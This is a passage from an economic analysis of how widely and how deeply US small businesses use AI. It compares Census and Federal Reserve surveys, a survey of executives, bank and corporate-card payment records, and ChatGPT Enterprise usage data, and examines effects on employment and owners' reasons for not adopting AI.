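The SBU rate is 60 points above the BTOS rate. Allen argues that differences in firm size probably explain a considerable share of the gap, since the SBU has many more large firms and its published rate weights firms by employment. Using the Census supplement, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use at 32 percent with employment weights, instead of 18. Weighting therefore explains about 14 of the 60 points, less than a quarter of the gap. The other 46 points remain between two figures that both describe the share of jobs at firms using AI.

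The SBU's list probably explains much of the remaining gap. The BTOS question is also about AI in general and includes machine learning among its examples, so a firm that sorts invoices with machine learning should answer yes to both surveys. But "data processing using machine learning" on a list is a much stronger reminder than the same phrase in brackets after a general question. In the SBU, firms that use some form of AI but not large language models account for about 24 percent of employment. Executives at these firms may be the most likely to answer no when asked just about "AI", especially if they take it to mean chatbots.

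The panel may also lean towards AI because it includes too many keen users of technology. To test the panel's quality, Yotzov and colleagues compared ten years of reported sales and employment growth with national statistics, and the two move closely together. However, they first adjusted the survey data to have the same average and variance as the official series, so the comparison supports the timing of the panel's ups and downs but not their level. Even a perfect match on growth wouldn't rule out too many keen users. Allen also raises the possibility that senior leaders now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

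Even some of the SBU's own researchers have quoted its rate without mentioning the weighting. In July 2026, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* that 78 percent of US firms were using AI, and that an update was coming soon. Another of the project's figures, 69 percent, is easy to misread because it is a four-country average that happens to be close to the equal-weighted US rate of 69.4 percent.

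The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers about their own use of generative AI, so no one has to answer for the whole firm. Its 41 percent can't be converted into a share of firms, but it does provide a useful test. If 41 percent of workers use generative AI for their jobs, then at least 41 percent must work somewhere with at least one user. The share would be exactly 41 percent only if all their colleagues used it too.

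In the Census supplement, firms whose workers used AI accounted for 41 percent of employment. The two surveys therefore agree only if every worker at those firms uses AI and nobody elsewhere does, which is hardly possible. If half the workers at such firms used it, the firms would have to employ about 82 percent of all workers, close to the SBU figure.

The test is imperfect because a survey of individuals includes government workers and self-employed people, whom the BTOS leaves out, and some workers may exaggerate their use. Even so, the BTOS very probably misses a good deal of use by employees. This matters less for small firms than it might seem. Firms with fewer than 50 employees account for only about 27 percent of employment, so most of the missing users could be in large companies.

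### Surveys by business associations and companies

Many of the highest figures for small firms come from organisations with a stake in the subject. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026), published on 2 October, reported that 66 percent of small businesses used AI, up from 58 percent in 2025 and 23 percent in 2023. A BTOS wave that ended two days later found a national rate of AI use of 24.6 percent.

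The Chamber is a business lobby, and its technology centre produced the report. The headline finding was that AI is creating jobs at small businesses. The report also found that six in ten worry about the costs of differing state laws on privacy and AI. This is a reason to check the survey question and sampling method before using the adoption rate, though it doesn't make the rate false. The Chamber's list of key findings gives neither. The survey probably overstates adoption, because a survey about technology appeals most to owners who use it.

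The Chamber's 66 percent isn't far out of line with the SBCS, though. In autumn 2025, 46 percent of small employers in the SBCS were using AI and another 15 percent planned to start within 12 months. If all those planning to start had done so and nobody had stopped, the rate would have been 61 percent by the time the Chamber published its figure. Surveys that put a broad question to a willing sample seem to produce results in this range, regardless of who runs them.

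The surveys agree more closely on recent growth than on the level of use. The Chamber's rate rose by 8 percentage points in a year. The BTOS rate rose by 7.3 points in 46 weeks, and the share of workers using generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey rose by 9.7 points in the year to November 2025. A consistent bias in a survey mostly affects the level, so comparing a survey with its own earlier rounds is safer than comparing it with a different survey, provided the organisers kept the same question and recruitment method.

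Some association surveys cover technology more broadly, and articles about AI can end up citing their figures. The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB, 2025) found that 57 percent of small business owners had introduced new or significantly improved technology in the previous two years. That includes any software or equipment, such as a new till. The figure is a useful measure of how willing small firms are to change, but not an estimate of AI adoption. Larger businesses in the survey were more likely to describe themselves as early adopters.

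A company that surveys its own customers doesn't get a representative sample of small firms. Customers of an online payroll or accounting service have already moved one part of the business to software, so they are likely to be more open to AI than a firm that still keeps paper records. Firms that have completed a business training programme lean the same way, since their owners had the ambition and the time to apply. Surveys like these are poor evidence about small firms in general, even when weighted by size and industry, but they can still be good for comparing groups of customers or following the same group over time.

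Surveys of big organisations don't describe the typical US business, which has fewer than five employees. *Firm Data on AI* cites a McKinsey estimate that 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025. Readers sometimes compare that figure with the BTOS as if both described the typical business.

### Figures from other countries

International comparisons have the same difficulties, and small changes in method can reverse the ranking of countries. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in three other countries about the SBU's list of technologies. Adoption was 71 percent in the United Kingdom, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia, compared with 78 percent in the United States.

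Australia's reported rate is 19 points below that of the United States, but it is unweighted, while the other three rates use employment weights. Comparing it with the equal-weighted US rate of 69.4 percent is fairer and cuts the gap to about 10 points. Some of the remaining gap could come from different mixes of firm sizes in the two samples.

British estimates vary as widely as American ones. The same paper lists an official survey that found 9 percent of firms using AI in 2023, an employer survey in which 25 percent had made specific investments in AI by 2024, and an Institute of Directors survey with a rate of 49 percent in 2025. The Bank of England's panel later found a rate of 71 percent. The dates explain part of the range. On the Bank's panel alone, the rate rose from 61 percent in early 2025 to 71 percent nine months later, in winter. The wording of the question also matters, because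 a firm can use a free chatbot without making a specific investment in AI.

Firm size explains less of the British gap than one might expect. The Bank's panel covers businesses with ten or more employees, and Yotzov and colleagues' estimates imply that a firm with 1,000 employees is about 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than one with 10. If the overall rate is around 70 percent, the rate among the panel's small firms is still above 50 percent. Executives of small firms on these panels report a lot of AI use, as they do in the SBCS.

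The most careful transatlantic comparison comes from economists at the St. Louis Fed. They began by noting that American workers report using AI more than European workers do, yet surveys of firms showed higher adoption in Europe. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates the European survey, which covers firms with at least 10 employees in 32 countries. National statistical offices show each firm a list of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition, image recognition and text generation, and ask whether the firm uses any of them for any business purpose.

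Among EU firms that use AI, 35 percent reported using it for marketing or sales, 31 percent for organising business processes, 23 percent for accounting and controlling, and only 21 percent for production processes. AI use for any purpose is therefore about five times as common as use in production. The two rates are also positively correlated across European countries.

The economists then applied the European pattern to the United States. In early 2025, about 7 percent of US firms used AI in production under the old BTOS wording, compared with an EU average of about 4 percent. That pattern implied that about 34 percent of US firms were using AI for some purpose, roughly the same as in the Netherlands. By November, the US production rate had risen to 10 percent, which raised the prediction to 45.4 percent. When the Census Bureau widened its question that month, it found that 17 percent of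 firms used AI.

The economists conclude that the low US figures mostly reflected a narrow question, but their data only partly support this. Widening the question raised the US rate by 7 points, from 10% to 17%, whereas the European pattern predicted a rise of 35 points. Something else, in either the American survey or the prediction, must account for the other 28 points.

Leaving out firms with fewer than 10 employees makes little difference to the BTOS rate, so firm size doesn't explain the disagreement. The list of eight technologies is a more likely explanation. A manager who answers no to a general question about AI may recognise "speech recognition" as the program that transcribes the firm's phone calls. The St. Louis Fed economists point out that the two BTOS supplements, one with a longer list of technologies and the other with a longer list of business functions, both found higher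 adoption than the core question.

The prediction may also have been too high because the two production questions don't match. European firms choose from a list of purposes that includes "production processes", and a law firm that drafts contracts with AI might choose a different purpose. US firms answered a question about "producing goods or services", which would include drafting contracts. If the American question covered more kinds of use, multiplying its result by five would give too high a figure. The method also becomes less reliable at higher rates. Only Austria and Sweden were above the 7 percent that US firms had reached in early 2025, so there was little or no European data for predicting what 10 percent would mean.

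Even without the prediction, the BTOS rate looks low by European standards. Five times the EU's 4 percent is about 20 percent, slightly more than the reworded BTOS found, even though American workers use AI more than European ones. The simplest explanation is that asking about a list of technologies identifies users whom a single question misses. Until the European and American surveys use the same question, there is little basis for saying whether small firms in Europe are ahead of or behind those in the United States.

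### Choosing a source

Allen recommends using the BTOS to measure the share of US businesses using AI, the Real-Time Population Survey to measure the share of the labour force using generative AI at work, and the SBU as an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI through their employer. That is sensible advice, with some additions for small firms.

| Question | Best source | Main caution |
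|---|---|---|
| What share of US employer firms use AI in the business, and is it rising? | BTOS | Misses some use by employees and some embedded or occasional use |
| What share of small US employers use AI at all, including trials? | SBCS | Convenience sample that probably leans high |
| Do non-employers use AI less than small employers? | SBCS | Same sampling problem for both groups |
| What share of US workers use generative AI at work? | Real-Time Population Survey | Doesn't show how users are spread across firms |
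| What share of US jobs are at firms using AI? | SBU, as an upper limit | Mostly reflects large firms |
| How do European countries compare with each other? | Eurostat's survey | Leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees |

Probably the most common question is how many small employers have anyone using AI for work, and no survey yet answers it well. A good answer would require putting the SBCS question to a random sample. For the end of 2025, the Census supplement suggests a minimum of about 23 percent, and the SBCS figure of 46 percent is probably too high. Allowing for the supplement's short reference period and a moderate bias in the SBCS sample, the most plausible figure is in the thirties, though this is a judgement based on those limits, not a measurement.

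## Checking surveys against payment and usage records

The results of a survey of AI use depend on who answers and how they understand the question. Banks, card companies and AI developers keep records that avoid both problems. If a firm paid OpenAI $20 in March, the payment appears in its account whether or not the owner thinks of ChatGPT as AI. But these records have gaps, and at the end of 2025 estimates based on them differed almost as much as survey estimates did.

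### What a payment shows and what it misses

A payment has an exact date and amount, so a researcher can see when a firm first bought a tool, whether it renewed and how much it spent. Bank records also cover earlier years, so economists who became interested in AI in 2023 could look up what the same firms had bought in 2019, which few owners would remember reliably.

Free use is the biggest gap in payment records. In July 2026, 83 percent of about 700 small business owners told Chase, a large US bank, that they used AI in their business. But only about 16 percent of the bank's small business customers paid for an AI tool that month with a Chase business credit card, according to Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey included owners who bank elsewhere and some customers will have paid in other ways. But Intuit's *2026 AI Impact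 Report* (2026) shows a similar difference. In January 2026, 77 percent of the US businesses surveyed by Intuit, which makes the accounting program QuickBooks, used AI at least once a month. Only 12 percent of those with payment records had paid for a standalone AI tool at any time from 2021 to 2025.

Payment records also miss AI built into software that a firm buys for other reasons. Google includes its Gemini model in Workspace, its package of email and office programs. Ramp, a corporate card company, warns in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that its own figures probably leave out many firms that use Gemini this way.

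Company payment records also miss employees who pay for a chatbot personally or use a free one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* gives a sense of how many people this could involve. Owners can also use personal or free accounts, probably most often in one-person businesses, where personal and company spending are easy to mix.

Payment records can also count firms that don't use AI, but these errors are likely to be smaller. A firm may keep paying for a subscription it no longer uses, or buy something other than AI from a company on the researchers' list.

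### Small firms that bank with Chase

The most detailed study of payments is the JPMorganChase Institute's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026), in which Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua followed 4.6 million firms with Chase business accounts from 2019 to 2025. A firm of any headcount counted as small if it had at most three business deposit accounts and at most three locations, and worked in one of 15 industries typical of small business. The researchers searched the accounts for payments to more than 500 AI services, from marketing software to chatbots.

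Their main measure is the ever-adopter rate, the share of firms that had paid for AI at least once. It was 5.2 percent at the start of 2023, 8.3 percent at the end of that year, 11.6 percent in 2024 and 17.7 percent in December 2025. The Institute sometimes gives the date of the 5.2 percent figure only as 2023, which makes the rise look about a year quicker than it was. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, gives the month as January.

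The share of firms that paid for generative AI each year rose from 0.61 percent in 2022 to 3.75 percent in 2023, 6.28 percent in 2024 and 12.03 percent in 2025. This annual share is better evidence of spreading use than the ever-adopter rate because it would fall if enough firms cancelled. The share paying for marketing AI, the most common kind before ChatGPT, rose only from 2.2 to 2.7 percent over the same period.

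The JPMorganChase Institute doesn't publish the share of firms that paid for any kind of AI in 2025, but its tables allow a rough estimate. Adding up the shares for each type of service gives 20.9 percent, which counts some firms more than once. Among firms that paid, 72.5 percent bought one service, 18.1 percent bought two and 9.4 percent bought three or more, for an average of at least 1.37. Dividing 20.9 by 1.37 gives about 15 percent, though the share would be a little higher if many firms bought two services of the same type, such as two chatbots. On the 15 percent estimate, roughly one in seven firms that had ever adopted AI paid nothing that year.

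Intuit found a similar rate of lapsing in its own records, where 86 percent of US firms that paid for AI in 2024 were still paying in 2025.

Most firms that pay for generative AI do so fairly regularly. Wheat and colleagues called a firm a consistent user if it paid in at least half the months it was present that year, or if its spending was in the top tenth. Consistent users outnumbered sporadic ones by about 1.6 to 1 in 2021. The ratio fell to 1.2 in 2023, as newcomers tried the tools, and recovered to between 1.7 and 1.8 in 2025. The share of generative AI customers making at least 12 payments a year rose from 4 percent to 30 percent. The researchers describe these firms as paying every month, but a firm with two subscriptions could make 12 payments in half a year. A firm on an annual plan would make only one payment a year and could be counted as sporadic, even if its staff used the tool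 every day.

Median spending among paying firms fell from about $80 a month in 2022 to $30 in 2025, mainly because newcomers bought cheap subscriptions. Firms that first paid in 2024 went from about $20 a month to $29 in 2025, while those that first paid in 2019 went from about $50 to $90 over six years. By 2025, 63 percent of paying firms spent $40 a month or less, and 16 percent spent more than $150.

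By December 2025, 26.1 percent of firms with employees and 15.3 percent of firms without had paid for AI tools at least once, up from 9.6 and 4.0 percent in January 2023. The gap widened in percentage points, although the rate for firms without employees grew faster in proportion. Revenue doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the rates among firms with less than $250,000 in yearly revenue were 27.6 and 14.3 percent. Wheat and colleagues suggest that having staff to set up and learn the tools matters more than having money. Some of the gap could also come from sole owners paying with personal cards.

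The researchers had to infer which firms were employers. They counted a firm as an employer if it had six months of payroll payments in the past year, or if it had more than $500,000 in total expenses, so the group probably includes some firms with high expenses but no staff.

### Why the newest firms look thirteen times faster

Wheat and colleagues compare firms by the year they were founded. It took 77 months for 10 percent of the firms founded in 2019 to pay for AI, but six months for those founded in 2025, which they describe as almost 13 times faster.

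The last column of the table below shows roughly when each group reached 10 percent, counting the months from 1 July of each founding year.

| Year founded | Had paid for AI by end of first month (%) | Months until 10% had paid | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.2 | 77 | December 2025 |
| 2020 | 1.7 | 62 | September 2025 |
| 2021 | 1.7 | 51 | October 2025 |
| 2022 | 1.5 | 37 | August 2025 |
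| 2023 | 1.6 | 23 | June 2025 |
| 2024 | 4.1 | 15 | October 2025 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 6 | January 2026 |

All seven groups reached 10 percent at nearly the same time. (The data end in December 2025, so the last date should be slightly earlier. Only firms founded in the first half of 2025 had been open for six months by then.)

The 77 months and the six months mostly measure how old the firms were when cheap, useful AI became available. If a popular tool had gone on sale one day in 2025 and 10 percent of every group had bought it that day, the oldest firms would still appear to have taken more than six years and the newest a few months. The ratio of 13 therefore doesn't show that diffusion became 13 times faster.

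The way firms are counted may exaggerate the difference further. These groups were only just reaching 10 percent when the rate for all active firms was well above that, most likely because the groups include firms that have since closed. A restaurant that opened in 2019 and failed in 2021 could not have bought ChatGPT, but it would still lower the rate for the 2019 group.

Some evidence suggests that new firms are quicker to take up generative AI. The first-month figures, which compare firms of the same age, rose fourfold between the 2023 and 2025 groups. But the share of all firms paying for generative AI rose more than threefold over the same two years, so much of the increase among new firms reflects a change that affected firms generally. A fairer test would take firms that had never paid for AI by, say, September 2025 and compare the share of each age group that started paying in October.

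### Ramp's customers

Ramp's figures are much higher. More than 85,000 US businesses use Ramp's cards and bill payment service, and each month Ramp (2026) calculates the share of them that paid for AI. This share, the Ramp AI Index, measures current users.

In September 2026, Ramp's rate was 50.0 percent for small businesses, 62.5 percent for medium-sized ones, 65.7 percent for large ones and 55.9 percent overall. Ramp sorts firms by size with a model that uses both revenue and number of employees, so "small" has no simple cut-off. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) put the overall rate at 56.8 percent in October, when the BTOS rate was about 24 percent.

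Ramp's customers don't resemble businesses in general, so the index can't establish what share of all businesses pay for AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nevertheless summarises it as showing that more than half do. Judging by the published rates for the three firm sizes, only 53 to 62 percent of the firms in the index are small, even by Ramp's definition. Ramp also serves many venture-backed technology companies, which spend heavily on AI. TechInformed reports a median of $76 per employee a month at venture-backed firms that pay for AI, compared with $7 at firms owned by private equity.

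Adjusting for industry wouldn't solve the problem. In construction, 43.2 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI in September 2026 alone, while only 8.9 percent of Chase's small construction firms had ever paid by 2025. Nine months of growth can't explain a gap that large. A builder who manages expenses through a platform like Ramp is probably bigger and keener on software than most builders.

The index is more useful for following change, if read with care. It rose by 12.1 percentage points in the year to September 2026. In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Ramp announced that it had changed its method and would concentrate on how much firms spend, because the share using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". At 12 points a year, the index would still take more than three years to reach 100%. The sample has also grown, from just over 70,000 firms at the time of that announcement, and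 new customers may differ from old ones, which could affect the trend.

Ramp had argued for months that the old BTOS wording was too narrow. The Census Bureau's own interviews supported this, because some people who first answered no turned out to be using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. But even the new wording gave a rate far below the 46.6 percent Ramp reported for December 2025. The unusual mix of Ramp's customers is probably the main cause of the remaining gap.

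### What usage records add

A developer's records can show whether anyone uses a tool after a firm has paid for it. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces, between January 2024 and March 2026. The authors are OpenAI staff and paid contractors. Their analysis of workers covers 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, all from six months after each organisation signed up.

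To study firm size, the researchers matched customers to financial data on US public companies and found usable records for 417. These companies had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424 at public companies that hadn't bought the product. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely than the rest to sign up in a given year, and those in the top 5 percent were 9.8 points more likely. The true gaps are probably wider, because the researchers included only a random sample of customers to protect OpenAI's commercial information. For the same reason, the study can't provide an adoption rate.

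Among companies that had signed up, larger ones used ChatGPT less per employee. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for all customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew fourfold among organisations that had already joined by June 2025, an increase that a count of adopters would miss. In 12 of the 521 company-years in the data, the company had an account but sent no messages.

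This is weak evidence about small firms, as Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge. A company with 424 employees is near the upper limit of what the US government calls small, and adoption could vary with size quite differently among shops and startups. The study also leaves out personal accounts, OpenAI's cheaper subscriptions and all rival products, so a company without ChatGPT Enterprise could still use AI heavily.

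### Making the bank and Census figures agree

The main rates for the end of 2025 were as follows.

| Source | Firms covered | What counts | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuit | US QuickBooks businesses with payment records | Paid for standalone AI at any time, 2021–2025 | 12 |
| JPMorganChase Institute | Small firms banking with Chase | Ever paid for AI since 2019 | 17.7 |
| JPMorganChase Institute | Employers only | Ever paid for AI since 2019 | 26.1 |
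| Ramp | Ramp customers of all sizes | Paid for AI in December | 46.6 |
| BTOS | US employer firms of all sizes | Used AI in the previous two weeks, paid or free | About 18 |

Wheat and colleagues point out that their 17.7 percent is in line with the BTOS, but the match is largely a coincidence. Their figure includes non-employers, which the BTOS leaves out, and firms that stopped paying years ago. It excludes free use, which the BTOS counts. Chase's 26.1 percent rate for employers is the one to compare with the BTOS, and it needs several adjustments before the two agree.

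The biggest adjustment is for firms that no longer pay. About 14 percent of firms that had ever adopted AI paid nothing in 2025. If none of the sporadic users paid in December either, the share not paying that month would be about 45 percent. The calculation below assumes 35 percent, then removes firms that bought only older kinds of AI, such as marketing software, which their owners may not think to report. About a fifth of the firms that paid in 2025 bought only these older kinds.

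| Step | Share of employer firms (%) |
|---|---|
| Had ever paid for AI | 26.1 |
| Not paying in December | −9.1 |
| Paying only for older kinds of AI | −3.6 |
| Reporting AI use without paying | +4.6 |
| BTOS rate | 18.0 |

The last adjustment is set to make the total come out right. Under this mix, fewer than 5 percent of employers would be using AI without paying for it. Changing the assumption about lapsed payers moves that share only between about zero and 7 percent.

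That is hard to believe when owners are several times more likely to say they use AI than to pay for it. Suppose instead that 10 percent of employers used only free or built-in AI. To keep the total at 18 percent, only 8 percent could be paying for generative AI, compared with about 13 percent in the calculation. Chase's employers would then have to be more than one and a half times as likely to pay as employers in general. Chase customers may well be somewhat keener on AI than average, but it is more likely that many free users, and some paying ones, answer no to the Census Bureau.

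The card data for July 2026 suggest the same. The 16 percent of businesses that paid that month included non-employers. If employers were ahead by the same proportion as in the Institute's study, between 20 and 24 percent of them were paying, depending on how many employers the sample contained. The BTOS rate was then just under 22 percent, so paying firms alone could account for nearly all of it. The estimate may be too high, because Chase counted only businesses that used their cards, and these may be more likely to buy software online. But Chase also left out firms with less than two years of account history, and the Institute's results suggest that new firms are among the most likely to buy.

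Matching BTOS answers to payment records for the same firms in the same weeks would settle most of this. Counting the firms that pay but answer no would show how much use the survey misses, and counting those that answer yes without paying would do the same for the bank's records. The Census Bureau and a bank would need a secure way to match firms, perhaps through their tax numbers. A bank could run a smaller version by putting the Census question to its own customers and asking permission to check their payment records. Neither study would detect employees who use personal AI accounts without telling anyone, so the researchers would also need to survey staff at some of the same firms.

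## Finding out how deeply small firms use AI and why others do not

A bakery that uses a chatbot to draft one advertisement a fortnight counts the same in an adoption rate as one that has rebuilt its bookkeeping around AI. The rate can therefore double while most firms work much as before, or stay flat while existing users do far more with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve Board staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI either not very intensively or not at all.

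The most detailed evidence on depth comes from the Census supplement of late 2025 and early 2026, to which about 117,000 firms responded.

### What AI-using firms do with it

One measure of depth is the number of business functions in which a firm uses AI, and 57 percent of adopters use it in three or fewer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that sales and marketing is the most common, at 52 percent of AI-using firms, followed by strategy and business development at 45 percent and IT at 41 percent. Distribution, production and sourcing are the least common.

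These figures cover firms of every size, but they can't be far off for small ones, because firms with 50 or more employees make up only about 7 percent of AI users at the October 2026 adoption rates. If all of those larger users had AI in four or more functions, the share of smaller users with AI in three or fewer would be 61 percent. If all of the larger users had it in three or fewer, that share would be 54 percent. The same reasoning puts the share of smaller users with AI in sales and marketing between 48 and 56 percent.

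Counting the functions in which a firm uses AI can understate how deeply a very small firm uses it. A bakery has no research department and probably no one in charge of human resources. If its owner uses AI for advertising, accounts and ordering, that may cover nearly all of its office work, yet the bakery still falls in the "three or fewer" group. A fairer measure would be the share of a firm's own functions in which it uses AI.

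Workers' use of generative AI is similarly concentrated in a few tasks. In firms whose staff use it, 85 percent use it for writing or editing, 50 percent to search for information or technical help, 47 percent to analyse documents and 13 percent for coding. About 65 percent use it for three or fewer kinds of task.

The Census Bureau also asked AI-using firms what they had used AI for in the previous six months. The national answers below come from Tabarrok and from the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Firms could choose more than one answer. The last column is based on the assumption that 18 percent of all firms use AI.

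| Use of AI | Share of AI-using firms (%) | Approximate share of all firms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplemented or enhanced an employee's work | 44 | 8 |
| Replaced existing software or equipment | 16 | 3 |
| Introduced a task nobody had been doing | 11 | 2 |
| Performed a task an employee used to do | 10 | 2 |
| None of these | 51.5 | 9 |

The last row changes the meaning of an often-quoted result. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* states in its abstract that 66 percent of users rely on AI solely to augment tasks, which means helping employees with work they still do. But only 48.5 percent of users reported any of the listed effects, so the 66 percent can't be a share of all users and is almost certainly a share of that 48.5 percent. The paper also gives 91 percent for firms that augment tasks with or without other effects, and 44 divided by 48.5 is 91 percent. If the 66 percent has the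 same base, firms that only augment tasks are about a third of AI users. About half of users noticed no effect on tasks.

Few firms have used AI to replace tasks done by employees, and most of those have replaced only a small number. Among firms where AI had taken over some employee tasks, 71 percent reported a small number, 22 percent a moderate number and 7 percent a large number. Two years earlier, 13 percent reported a moderate number and 2.4 percent a large number, so replacement has deepened where it happens. Even so, only about one in 800 US employers has handed over a large number of tasks.

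Most firms that use AI did little to prepare for it, which is the clearest sign that their use is shallow. Sixty-four percent changed nothing about the business to use it. Fifteen percent trained existing staff, another 15 percent built new workflows, and just over 1 percent hired anyone with AI skills.

### How owners describe their use

In the Federal Reserve Banks' Small Business Credit Survey (SBCS), owners most often report using AI for writing or marketing, individual productivity, and planning or analysis. Just under a quarter of AI-using employers use it for a single task. A majority of AI users report higher productivity (Martin, 2026, *Key insights from the 2025 Small Business Credit Survey*), but the Reserve Banks did not ask how much higher. Most users also reported that their sales had not changed.

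The San Francisco Fed found that non-employers were more likely than employers to describe AI as fully integrated into their operations, with the widest gap between non-employers and firms with 50 to 499 employees. Non-employers were also more likely to call AI very important to their core goods and services. Larger firms are more likely to adopt AI, but they can still be less likely to integrate it fully. If a freelance translator uses a chatbot on every job, AI is in nearly everything the business does. A manufacturer with 200 staff could have 40 heavy users in its offices and still describe its use as partial.

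Time spent using AI is a more direct measure of depth, though there is little data on it for small firms. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives in their four-country survey used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

Counting tools is a less informative way to measure how deeply firms use AI. Hale (2026), in *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*, reported that the number of AI tools in use at small businesses had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years. But a firm can expand its use a great deal without buying another tool, since one chatbot can write advertisements, check contracts and explain a tax form. A firm that replaced three specialised AI programs with one general one would appear to be using AI less.

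How deeply firms use AI can also change faster than yearly surveys show. At a San Francisco Fed event in May 2026, Hope Hartman, who runs a small business advice centre in Colorado, described clients who had mostly used AI for marketing content six months earlier and were now trying it for operations, financial analysis and market research. This is one adviser's impression, based on owners who had sought advice. In Ireland, The Irish Times' *Fewer than one in five small firms have built AI into their* (2026) reported a survey in which under a fifth of small firms had made AI part of their business model. The Small Firms Association described a "significant gap" between basic use and strategic adoption.

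### Fewer jobs, or fewer hires

Tabarrok reports the supplement's finding that over six months AI raised total employment at 2.3 percent of AI-using firms, lowered it at 2.0 percent and left it unchanged at 95.7 percent. Answers were similar across firm sizes. The Census Bureau put the question only to AI users, so the 2 percent that news reports often give as a share of all firms is closer to 0.4 percent.

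The SBCS shows slightly more change among the smallest employers. Well over half of AI users in every size class reported no change in payroll costs, but firms with fewer than ten employees that did report a change more often reported a decrease than an increase. Among firms of all sizes that reported a change in headcount, the median change was a loss of one employee.

Owners may not notice the main effect, though. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) links Denmark's official survey of firms' IT use to monthly wage records. It measures each firm's employment against the path it had already been on, then compares firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that had not adopted it. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen 11 percent further behind its earlier path than at the non-adopters. The whole gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, at adopters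 with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff.

An owner who did not advertise a vacancy could honestly report that AI had not changed employment. The Census question also covers only six months, which is short given that the Danish gap was 6 percent after two years and grew later. But firms that adopted AI in 2023 were early and may not resemble later adopters. Some may have adopted AI because they already expected to hire less, and comparing a firm with its own past does not rule that out.

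The way a firm deepens its use of AI seems to matter for jobs. In the Census supplement, firms that used AI in more business functions or had invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report employment decreases. Using AI in more of workers' tasks had no significant link with decreases once the economists accounted for functions and investment. These are correlations, but they are a reason to distinguish use in more tasks from use in more functions.

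### When workers use AI and the firm does not

The supplement's figures for firms' and workers' AI use differ partly because the Census Bureau asked about businesses' use over two weeks but employees' use over six months.

The two also differ in real ways. An owner may know that an employee uses a free chatbot but not regard it as something the business does. Nearly all the worker use involves generative AI. Employees used generative AI for work in 20.8 percent of firms and AI of any kind in 22.6 percent, so staff used only older types of AI in about 2 percent of firms.

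A firm can also use AI when its employees don't, because some software runs without anyone operating it. An online shop might have a bot that answers customers overnight and an advertising service that uses AI to set its bids, while its three staff never use AI for their own tasks.

TechInformed points out that the figures on workers are less reliable for larger firms because they come from whoever answered for the firm, not from the workers. Allen adds that respondents may disagree about how substantial a use must be to be worth reporting.

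The distinction matters for depth because informal use is fragile. If only one employee knows how to use a chatbot to write a decent quotation, the firm stops using AI when that person leaves. Nobody else has learned from it, and the results may be going unchecked.

### What owners mean by "not applicable"

In the supplement, 56.2 percent of US firms did not plan to use AI in the next six months, and another 22.2 percent did not know whether they would. The Census Bureau asked the firms with no plans why. The most common reason was that AI was "not applicable" to the business, followed by a lack of knowledge about what AI can do, and both were more common than cost.

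JBizNews' *U.S. Census Bureau Finds Only 18% of American Businesses Are Using AI* (2026) reported that nearly 82 percent of firms with fewer than five employees said AI was not applicable. If that figure is right, it covers only the firms that gave reasons, and applying it to the national 56.2 percent gives about 46 percent of all the smallest employers. But 82 percent is also the share of all US firms that did not report using AI, and the writer may have confused the two, so the ranking of reasons is more reliable than the figure.

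The group is much smaller in the SBCS, where only 33 percent of small employers had no plans to use AI. Of these, over half called it not applicable and 30 percent preferred not to use it, according to the Federal Reserve Banks. So at least 17 percent of all small employers considered AI not applicable, and about 10 percent preferred not to use it. The survey's broader question and its reliance on firms that chose to take part probably both lower these shares. The share with no plans was about the same in every size class below 50 employees and much lower among firms with 50 to 499.

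"Not applicable" could mean that the firm has little work AI can do, that the owner doesn't know what AI can do, or that the owner doesn't want it.

Whether a firm uses AI depends partly on the kind of work it does. In May 2026, about 14 percent of retailers used AI, compared with nearly 40 percent of firms in the information sector. Asked about AI, one restaurant told the Reserve Banks, "No, we make cheeseburgers." Taipei Times (2024) quoted Census researchers who thought that barbers, nail salons and dry cleaners might not yet see a use for AI.

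Yet other restaurants in the same survey used AI to design menus. Even a barber answers messages, posts opening hours and keeps accounts. Suppose this work takes two hours a week and AI would save a quarter of that time. The half hour saved is real, but an owner could reasonably ignore it. For many firms, "not applicable" may therefore be literally wrong but a fair judgement of how little they would gain.

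A lack of tasks suited to AI can't fully explain why some small firms don't use it, because people who do similar work make different choices. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey to compare workers' AI use across occupations and tasks. Workers used generative AI in a wide range of occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half did. The data describe individuals rather than firms, but the distinction matters little for very small businesses.

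Some owners say they lack the knowledge to use AI. One told the Reserve Banks, "I don't know how and there's nobody to teach me." In the Irish survey, 31 percent of firms that didn't use AI cited a lack of technical expertise. In the SBCS, older owners and rural firms are less likely to use AI. This could reflect a lack of knowledge or nearby help, but it could also reflect reluctance or, for rural firms, a different mix of industries.

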